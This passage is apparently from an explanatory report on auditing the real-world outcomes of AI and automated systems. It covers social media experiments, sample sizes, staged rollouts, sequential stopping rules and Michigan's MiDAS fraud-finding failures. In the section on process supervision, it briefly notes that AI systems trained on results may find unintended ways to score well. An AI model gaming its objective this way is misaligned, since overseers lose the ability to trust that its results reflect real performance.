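People wanted a substantial payment to give up Facebook, even though using it made them feel slightly worse on average. This could be rational, since people may value Facebook for news or contact with relatives even if it doesn't make them happier. But those who had left used it 23% less after the experiment, and the payment they wanted for leaving again fell by up to 14%, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it. The experiment couldn't show how leaving would affect people who wanted more than $102 to do it. These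 people may get the most from Facebook or be the most dependent on it.

Two much larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott et al. (2025) compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Staying off for all six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. According to Business Today (2026), the researchers equate an effect of this size to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

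Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The effect was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. Because the analysis by age and sex was exploratory, this is weak evidence that Instagram harms young women in particular, but it is a good reason to run a new experiment on them.

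People who left Facebook in 2018 spent less time online. Business Today reports that in 2020, people moved to other apps instead. The 2020 experiments therefore come closer to measuring Facebook's effect relative to other social media than relative to time offline.

### Why removing one person differs from removing everyone

A student who quits Instagram when her friends don't may miss party invitations sent there. If her friends all quit too, they would invite each other some other way. An experiment that has only scattered individuals quit includes the harm of being left out, so it can understate the benefit of everybody quitting. It can also overstate that benefit if people who quit still hear the news from friends who stayed.

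Economists call such effects on other people *spillovers*. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10. A company that looked only at the first amount for its app would conclude that students valued the app highly, and would miss that many were worse off because it was popular.

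Researchers can estimate an app's effect on a whole community if it arrives in different places at different times. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That estimate includes the effect on students who never joined, but it applies to an early version of Facebook without most of today's features.

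An auditor can measure spillovers directly by also randomising how many people in each place leave an app. For example, an experiment could randomly assign schools to have none, all or a random half of their pupils leave it.

| School | Average wellbeing of pupils who keep the app | Average wellbeing of pupils who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 60 | – |
| Half leave | 59 | 61 |
| Everyone leaves | – | 64 |

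Comparing pupils within the middle group of schools, where half kept the app, gives a benefit of 2 points, while comparing whole schools gives 4. Pupils who kept the app at the middle schools scored 1 point lower than pupils at schools where everyone kept it, perhaps because some of their friends had stopped replying.

Chatbots can have spillovers too. If a teenager talks to a chatbot instead of ringing a friend, the friend loses a conversation as well. A trial that surveys only the teenager would miss the effect on the friend.

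### How many people it takes

For an average score, the sample-size formula from the Penda trial becomes

n per arm = 2 × 7.84 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 requires 15.68 / 0.01 = 1,568 people per arm, or about 1,570. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, this is an effect of 2 points. The table allows for 20% of people dropping out, and then for adjusting each person's final score for their starting score. The adjustment assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, which cuts the required number by about half.

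| Effect | People per arm | With 20% dropout | With dropout and adjustment for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 490 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,960 | 1,000 |
| 0.06 (Facebook, 2020) | 4,360 | 5,440 | 2,780 |
| 0.041 (Instagram, 2020) | 9,330 | 11,660 | 5,950 |

By this standard, the OpenAI and MIT trial was small. It had about 327 people for each way of talking, enough for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.22 standard deviations before any adjustment. Kirk and colleagues could detect an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations when they compared everyone who finished the four weeks with everyone who finished after a single conversation. Their null result is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but they could easily have missed an effect the size of Facebook's in 2020.

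Randomising whole schools to capture spillovers requires many more people. With 200 pupils per school and an intracluster correlation of 0.02, clustering multiplies the required sample by about 5. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would then take about 7,800 pupils, or 39 schools, in each arm.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for most individuals to notice, but it can matter for a product with millions of users. Suppose 5% of users have wellbeing scores low enough that they need help, and an update lowers everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share who need help rises to about 6.1%, which is about 110,000 more people among 10 million users.

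Averages are a poor way to find harm concentrated in a few people. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations with ChatGPT. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people per arm. Suppose instead that the auditor could use the company's logs to identify a group in which 20% would suffer this harm. The average effect in that group would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 400 people per arm would be enough. The auditor has to select the group by how people used the chatbot before the trial, because the chatbot may change how much they use it afterwards.

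### Missing answers and changing standards

People who feel worse may be the first to stop answering surveys, which can make a harmful chatbot look harmless. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 people (37.1%) answered the second survey. The paper corrects for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left. Kirk and colleagues kept a much larger share of their participants, with 89% finishing the four-week trial and 87% finishing the single-conversation trial.

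The best remedy is to keep surveying people after they stop using the product, and to pay them for their answers just as current users are paid. Someone who won't complete the full survey may still answer a single question by text message. For those who still don't answer, the auditor can calculate how much worse off they would need to be than those who did to change the conclusion, as with patients lost to follow-up.

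Participants can also guess what a study is about. People who leave Facebook know they have left, and many have read that Facebook is bad for them, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. The 2020 experiments reduced this problem by having the comparison group leave for a week as well. For chatbots, an auditor can compare two versions without telling people how they differ, or give the comparison group another activity, such as the word games. The auditor can also add a negative control, such as a question about how noisy the person's street is. If people with the chatbot also report quieter streets, they are probably giving more positive answers in general.

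The hardest problem to detect is a change in the standard people use to judge themselves. Someone used to a chatbot that always replies at once and never loses patience may start to find her friends disappointing and rate herself as lonelier, even though her friendships are the same. Whether that counts as harm is debatable, but it differs from losing friends. Random assignment cancels out changes in standards that happen to everyone, such as those from taking the same survey repeatedly, but not those the chatbot causes.

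To check whether people's standards have shifted, an auditor can ask everybody to rate the same fictional person, such as a woman who sees one close friend a week and spends most evenings alone. If people with the chatbot rate her as lonelier than the comparison group does, their standards have probably shifted. The auditor can also ask people at the end to rate how they felt at the start. A person who scored herself 6 out of 10 both times, but now says she was a 4 at the start, has improved by her current standards. But people's memories are unreliable, and after spending a month on something, they like to think it helped. Counts of concrete events, such as meals with friends or nights of bad sleep, depend less on personal standards, so an auditor should collect some alongside any wellbeing scale.

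## Acting before the outcomes are in

While an organisation waits for proof of harm, it keeps exposing people to the system. Suppose a company enrols 10,000 people in an AI system on the first day of every month. The system raises the share who come to serious harm within a year from 2.0% to 2.5%, which is 50 extra people in each intake. The first intake's outcomes take 12 months to arrive, and the analysis takes another two. By then the company has enrolled 14 intakes, and the system has harmed or will harm 700 people.

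If the company gave the system to a random tenth of each intake, the number would fall to 70. But the first analysis would then cover only 1,000 people with the system and would probably miss the harm.

| Share given the system | Extra people harmed in 14 months | Chance that the first analysis detects it | Months until the chance reaches 80% | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 66% | 15 | 750 |
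| Half | 350 | 39% | 16 | 400 |
| A tenth | 70 | 16% | 22 | 110 |
| A hundredth | 7 | Under 10% | 91 | 46 |

The comparison group in the first row is an equal number of people from before the launch, so that row has all the weaknesses of a before-and-after study. In the other rows, the comparison group is the people who didn't get the system. Cutting the release from half to a tenth spares 290 people and takes six months longer. Cutting it further, to a hundredth, spares only 64 more and takes almost six years longer still.

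A limited release also does harm if the system turns out to help, because most people go without it. If the system had lowered the risk by half a point instead, releasing it to a tenth of people for 22 months would have left 990 people to suffer harm it could have prevented, compared with 400 for a release to half of people for 16 months. On these numbers, releasing to half does less expected harm than releasing to a tenth unless the system is more than about 67% likely to be harmful. The case for the smaller release is stronger if the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit, or if the harm can't be undone.

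When the finding arrives after 14 months, 11 of the 14 intakes are still in their first year. Some of the harm to them hasn't happened yet, and the company may be able to prevent it if it can still reach them.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. A 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed rules that the agency had supplied:

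1. The software compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. It treated silence as intentional fraud. It did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even from people who said they had made a mistake.
4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
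5. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, it moved to seize tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages.

Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts with the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2015 the agency demanded $34,475 from her, including $28,380 in penalties, because she hadn't answered a questionnaire in her online account. She admitted she had been deleting the agency's emails.

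Answering promptly didn't always help. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

The agency eventually reviewed every finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled after the computer, or about 70% of all 62,784. Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher figure, 93%, which comes from an earlier review of computer-made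 findings that the agency released and the Associated Press (2017) reported.

In most reversed cases, people had still received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. In others, the agency had misread their wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that staff had also handled, attributes 72% of reversals to averaging a person's pay over a whole quarter. This way, someone who earned $6,500 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming.

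The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That figure leaves out the bankruptcies and the months people spent without their money. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, though some of that presumably came from real fraud.

### How the errors came to light

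| Date | Warning | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| Around the launch | Its policy director advised against the fraud logic trees | Kept them, by his account |
| April 2015 | The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 | Kept the automated findings running |
| August 2015 | Staff told the director that the system found fraud too often | Switched off automated fraud findings |
| September 2015 | The US Department of Labor wrote that a computer may not decide fraud | Replied that it had found no such rule |
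| November 2015 | The Department formally found a breach of federal rules | Maintained that the rules set no such limit |
| February 2016 | State auditors criticised MiDAS | Said it generally agreed |

The backlog and the auditors' report are from FOX 17 (2016). Most of the rest is from the district court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw.

A caseworker could have checked a fraud finding within days of the computer making it. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 from the first month would have contained about 17 errors. Some of those errors depended on wage averaging, which federal officials disallowed only later, so a caseworker in 2013 might have accepted them. But a handful of files would have been enough to show that the computer treated silence as intent.

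Appeals couldn't replace such a sample, because they settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and people who don't know they have grounds to complain are the least likely to appeal.

A small release would have been enough to find errors this common. The computer made roughly 1,800 findings a month on its own. If the agency had automated a tenth of them for three months while staff checked the results, about 470 people would have had a wrong finding, compared with the roughly 34,000 who did over the 22 months.

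### Releasing in stages with a limit on harm

A company can work out how widely to release a system by first deciding how much harm it would accept before it can act:

share released = B / (n × L × h)

B is the largest number of people the company would accept harming, n is the number who could join each month, L is the number of months before it has results, and h is the largest extra risk to each person that it considers plausible. For the invented company, a limit of 100 people gives 100 / (10,000 × 14 × 0.005), or 14% of each intake. If h is 2 percentage points instead of 0.5, the share falls to 3.6%. Estimating h is the hard part, and a company keen to launch will be tempted to choose a low figure.

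Software companies have automated a version of this for features whose effects appear quickly. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) measures harm as the number of people with the feature multiplied by its effect on each. The harm might be, for example, the number of people who would have placed an order without the feature but now don't. After each stage, an algorithm picks the largest next stage that keeps the probability of an unacceptable loss below a preset level. The algorithm never expands the rollout beyond half of users, and the final step to everyone depends on a separate power calculation.

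*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) adds a total budget for harm. The company sets the budget in advance, along with the probability of exceeding it that it will accept. Each stage can use only what remains, and the release stops when the model's estimate of total harm reaches the budget. The company can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if developers expect to change the feature during the release.

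If outcomes take a year to appear, they come too late to decide the size of the next monthly stage. The invented company would have to stay at 14% until its first results arrive, or assume the worst plausible risk for everyone whose outcome is still pending. A surrogate measured earlier could shorten the wait, if effects on it reliably predict effects on the outcome.

The company should write down its chosen limit before launch. Michigan's agency had not committed to stopping at any particular figure, so the Department of Labor's warning led to an argument about what the regulations said. If the agency had committed in 2013 to switching off automated findings whenever more than one in ten in a monthly sample were wrong, there would have been much less to argue about.

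### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A stopping limit is useful only if somebody keeps checking the data against it, but each extra check adds to the chance of a false alarm. If the system is harmless, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the auditor runs it once. If the data arrive in equal batches and she tests all the data so far after each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

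Group sequential tests correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The table shows two common versions for five planned checks. Each entry is the p-value needed to stop. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system had no effect.

| Check | Ordinary test | Pocock limits | O'Brien–Fleming limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
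| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| **Chance of a false alarm over all five** | **14%** | **5%** | **5%** |

Suppose that at the first check, 140 of 5,000 people with the system have come to harm, compared with 100 of 5,000 without it. The p-value is 0.009, so the release would stop under the Pocock limits but continue under the O'Brien–Fleming limits. O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a trial designed to keep nearly all its power for the final analysis, but the Pocock limits are usually the better choice for a system that may be hurting people. The auditor can also set a looser limit for harm than for benefit, since a false alarm about harm may lead only to a temporary pause.

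Staff who watch a live dashboard may check it any number of times. *WATCH* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that allow a check after every case and work like a bet. Suppose 2% of people normally come to harm, and an auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the rate has risen to 4%. Her money doubles (4% / 2%) each time someone comes to harm and is multiplied by about 0.98 (96% / 98%) each time someone doesn't. If the rate is still 2%, the bet is fair and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most that chance of going off falsely, however often staff check.

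The alarm goes off after about 400 people on average if the true rate has doubled, but after about 4,000 if it has risen only to 3%, because the auditor set up the test to detect a larger increase.

Most of these methods monitor a model's data or its errors, so they can miss harm from a system that stays accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends tracking patients' outcomes as well. An auditor can apply the same kind of test to the difference in outcomes between people with and without the system, without needing to know the normal rate in advance.

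### Sequential checks on late results

Late outcomes reduce the benefit of being able to stop a sequential test early, but the test remains valid. The simplest valid approach is to include only people the auditor has followed for the full period. This ignores what she already knows about everyone else, such as a person who came to harm after three months. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (2022) develops estimates that use this partial information and shows that the standard stopping limits still work with them.

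The organisation also has to decide whether to keep enrolling people while it waits. Pausing makes the study longer, while continuing adds people who can't benefit from an early stop, known to trial statisticians as pipeline participants (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023, *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*). If the invented company gives the system to half of each intake, 70,000 people have it by the time the first analysis is ready, and that analysis covers only 5,000 of them. The paper also finds that checking too early can make a trial less efficient.

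The other 65,000 outcomes will arrive after the company has decided, and they may weaken the result that led it to stop. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) notes that such data can later be included in the decisive analysis, and cites a method by Hampson and Jennison for including them by design from the start. Without a plan, a company that dislikes the first result can keep waiting for a better one.

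Human judgements can also arrive late. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose between versions of a customer service system when a language model scores every conversation and people check a sample. They prove that their test stays valid when the human verdicts are late. The delay postpones the decision by at most the longest wait for a verdict and doesn't raise the cost of checking.

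### Incident reports and safety boards

Incident reports sometimes reveal harms that statistical tests can't detect because nobody thought to measure them, since anyone can describe what went wrong in their own words. A hospital or regulator that gets three reports of the same unexpected failure has good reason to investigate, even without knowing how common it is.

The reports don't give a rate of harm, because they don't show how many people used the tool. Even with user numbers, the rates can mislead, because people may report a larger share of one tool's harms than another's. Suppose two tools each have 30 reports of serious harm, one from 10,000 users and the other from a million. The first has a hundred times as many reports per user, but if people report half of its harms and only one in 200 of the second's, each tool has harmed 0.6% of its users. The AI Incident Database, a public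 collection of reported failures, lists MiDAS as a single incident, with news reports such as Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022) attached to it. Counting incidents there would give MiDAS's tens of thousands of wrong findings the same weight as one faulty decision.

In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should link incident reports to data on how widely people use each system. That would supply part of the missing denominator for calculating incident rates, but it would not show what share of harms people report.

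Someone also needs the authority to act on bad results. In large medical trials, an independent board sees the results for each group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The board of CAST, the trial of heart drugs that increased deaths, recommended stopping it well before the planned end. In Michigan, the people checking the system had helped to run it. The manager who led the project testified that he and the policy director had looked into complaints that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case". The agency's director received updates on the project every week or two and said she was unaware of any real problems, so an independent board would have needed its own sample of case files.

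### Planning to undo the harm

Switching a system off doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. Michigan's agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 but kept collecting money on earlier ones. It took $5,983.71 from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, between May 2014 and July 2016. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake.

There was often time to prevent such losses. In *FindLaw's copy of Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court observes that the four remaining plaintiffs lost money only months or years after the agency's findings. The interim review found that the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it reversed. In many of the others, it hadn't collected anything. Suspending collection on every automated finding on the day of the switch-off would have delayed collection from people who had committed fraud, but it would have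 spared many others a seizure.

Compensation took far longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state agreed to pay $20 million seven years later (State of Michigan, 2022). The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts their number at about 3,000, compared with the 49,910 people covered by the agency's review.

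An organisation can prepare for this before launch. It can record which version of the system made each decision, delay any step that is hard to reverse, set money aside, and decide who will qualify for a payment. It also needs a way to reach the people affected. When Michigan's agency wrote to Mendyk in October 2016 about its new decision, the letter came back undeliverable.

### Supervising the process instead

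An outcome audit comes too late for a failure that could kill many people at once, because the first recorded outcome is the disaster. Rare harms are nearly as difficult to audit, because showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 uses without a failure.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research non-profit Ought, argued that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people can understand, and check those steps instead of rewarding only the final result. For long-range forecasts or policy advice, the results come too late to learn from. A system trained on results may also find ways to score well that its developers never wanted. The essay is about building AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to auditing them. An auditor who can follow how a system reaches its decisions may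 find a fault before it hurts anyone.

Anyone who read the MiDAS rules in 2013 could have found a fault without any outcome data. The rules treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent, and the software had no means of judging intent. The policy director objected, but by his own account his advice "went unheeded".

Reviewers can miss a system's errors because they often share its designers' assumptions. Michigan's staff could also decide fraud cases themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the computer, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they had worked on. A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, but it had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", so the review it had in mind might not have protected many people. In CAST, too, a careful reviewer would probably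 have approved the reasoning behind the drugs, and only the deaths revealed the mistake.

Using an AI model as the reviewer doesn't solve this. Ao and colleagues prove that if the model's bias differs between the versions it compares, no number of its scores can guarantee picking the better one. Their method, which combines the model's scores with selected human checks, found the best version for sorting support tickets in all 40 trials, at about a tenth of the usual cost of human checking. The experiment treated the human verdicts as the truth, so it couldn't test for mistakes that the people and the model both made.

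Process review and outcome data fail in different ways, which is the best reason to use both. An organisation can have outsiders review the process before launch, release the system in stages, and then compare the outcomes with what the reviewers expected. If the reviewers approved something that later hurt people, the organisation learns how far to trust them where outcomes will never be available. For harms too rare to count, the organisation can track near misses, such as a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist caught. This assumes that near misses and disasters have the same causes, which may be false for the worst disasters.

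### Who has to collect outcome data

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to monitor them after sale. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices.

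Article 72 doesn't require a comparison group, so a provider can comply by tracking error rates and complaints, without estimating what would have happened to people if the system hadn't been used. A system like MiDAS might be exempt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and it can order follow-up studies of some products. For AI devices in general, it has mostly made recommendations rather than set requirements. Draft guidance in January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use, but it did not propose a new requirement. Neither document sets a general rule that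 manufacturers must have a comparison group to keep a device on the market.

Even a willing provider may be unable to do an outcome audit, because the records are in different hands.

| System | Who has the decisions | Who has the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital warning tool | The hospital, and sometimes the vendor | The hospital, other hospitals and the death register |
| Credit scoring | The lender | The lender, credit agencies and the applicants themselves |
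| Benefit fraud detection | The agency | Employers with weekly pay records, and appeal tribunals |
| Chatbot | The company | The users |

The EU places its duty on the provider, who often has the least access to outcomes and depends on what customers choose to share. A hospital can usually link its alerts to its patients' records, but needs outside help to learn who died at home. Michigan's agency could demand repayment from claimants, but it often struggled to get employers to supply the weekly wage figures that would have settled a case.

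A public body with legal access to several sets of records could link them and let auditors analyze the linked data without seeing names. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a similar plan by Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability. A national incident reporting system would help decide which systems to audit first, an independent board would certify auditors, and a regulator would arrange the auditors' access to company data. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which already has powers to obtain information from companies. Certified auditors would also get legal protection, since some companies have used anti-hacking laws against outsiders who tested their systems. For an outcome audit, the regulator would also have to obtain records about people who never used the system, which the company being audited usually doesn't have.
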